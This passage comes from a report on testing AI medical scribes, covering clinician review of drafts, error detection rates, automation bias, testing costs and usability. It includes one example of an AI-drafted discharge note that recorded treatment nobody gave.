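The MHRA's decision and NHS England's guidance both depend on a clinician reading the draft before it enters the record. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But garbled dictation may be easier to spot than a fluent fabrication. Professional transcriptionists also often correct dictated notes before the doctor sees them, so doctors reviewing alone may catch fewer errors.

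There is less evidence on text written by language models. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. In the experiment with messages to patients mentioned earlier, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. The tasks differ too much to give a general detection rate, but none of these results supports treating a signature as proof that a note is correct.

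The survey of GPs also shows how hard it is to judge reviewers by how much they edit. About 41% of those using scribes corrected nearly every note, while 16% corrected a tenth of their notes or fewer. The second group may have had better notes or read them less carefully.

A hospital can measure this directly by planting errors in drafts from simulated consultations and asking its clinicians to review them under normal time pressure. The share they miss gives a rough estimate of how many errors will reach the record:

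*error rate in signed notes* = *error rate in drafts* × *share that reviewers miss*

If 1% of drafts contain a critical error and clinicians miss a third of those errors, a hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year will sign about 333 with a critical error. If clinicians miss two-thirds, it will sign about 667. This estimate needs updating as scribes improve, because clinicians who rarely find an error may check less carefully. NHS England and MHRA list this tendency to trust software too readily, known as automation bias, among the risks boards should consider.

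Ontario's auditor recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed each note before it becomes final. That would make responsibility clear and might discourage signing unread notes, but a confirmation box can't show how carefully the clinician read the note.

### Cost and usability

Thorough testing is expensive. Liao and Chen estimate that a physician takes ten minutes and costs $50 to evaluate one AI summary, while a language model takes 16 seconds and costs two cents. At those prices, 3,000 evaluations would cost $150,000 with physicians and $60 with a model. Even the volunteers in the UC Davis trial graded only 4.7% of its 7,545 notes, by Taylor's count.

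A language model can do most of the checking for the types of error it detects well. If it catches 90% of planted wrong doses and finds none in 3,000 notes, the upper limit on the wrong-dose rate is about 1 in 900 notes. Physicians then need to check only the notes it flags and a random sample of the others. This works badly for omissions. At the 24.6% detection rate given earlier, finding none in 3,000 notes would only put the upper limit at about 0.4%. Physicians' time is better spent checking for omissions and writing the criteria and the identity cases.

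Hospitals can also share the testing. Canada Health Infoway's approach was meant to spare each province from evaluating the same products. English hospitals could likewise share all testing except what depends on the connection to their own records or on their own clinicians' habits. For a small clinic, a shared test is probably the only realistic way to get evidence from thousands of notes.

Another objection is that a test centred on severe errors may approve a scribe that is safe but tiresome to use. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Correcting a draft with no critical errors could still take longer than writing the note from scratch. The draft could also omit personal details, such as a patient's worries about treatment, that rarely count as critical but help the next doctor.

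Usability should be measured separately from critical errors, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on the other. CHAI has measures for editing burden, clinicians' mental workload and omitted personal context. Its reference point for time saved is about 15%, or 0.9 minutes per appointment. A hospital could first reject products that make too many critical errors, then choose among the rest by how much time they save and how well clinicians like them. It should keep monitoring usability after choosing a product, because a doctor who finds the drafts tedious may stop reading them closely.
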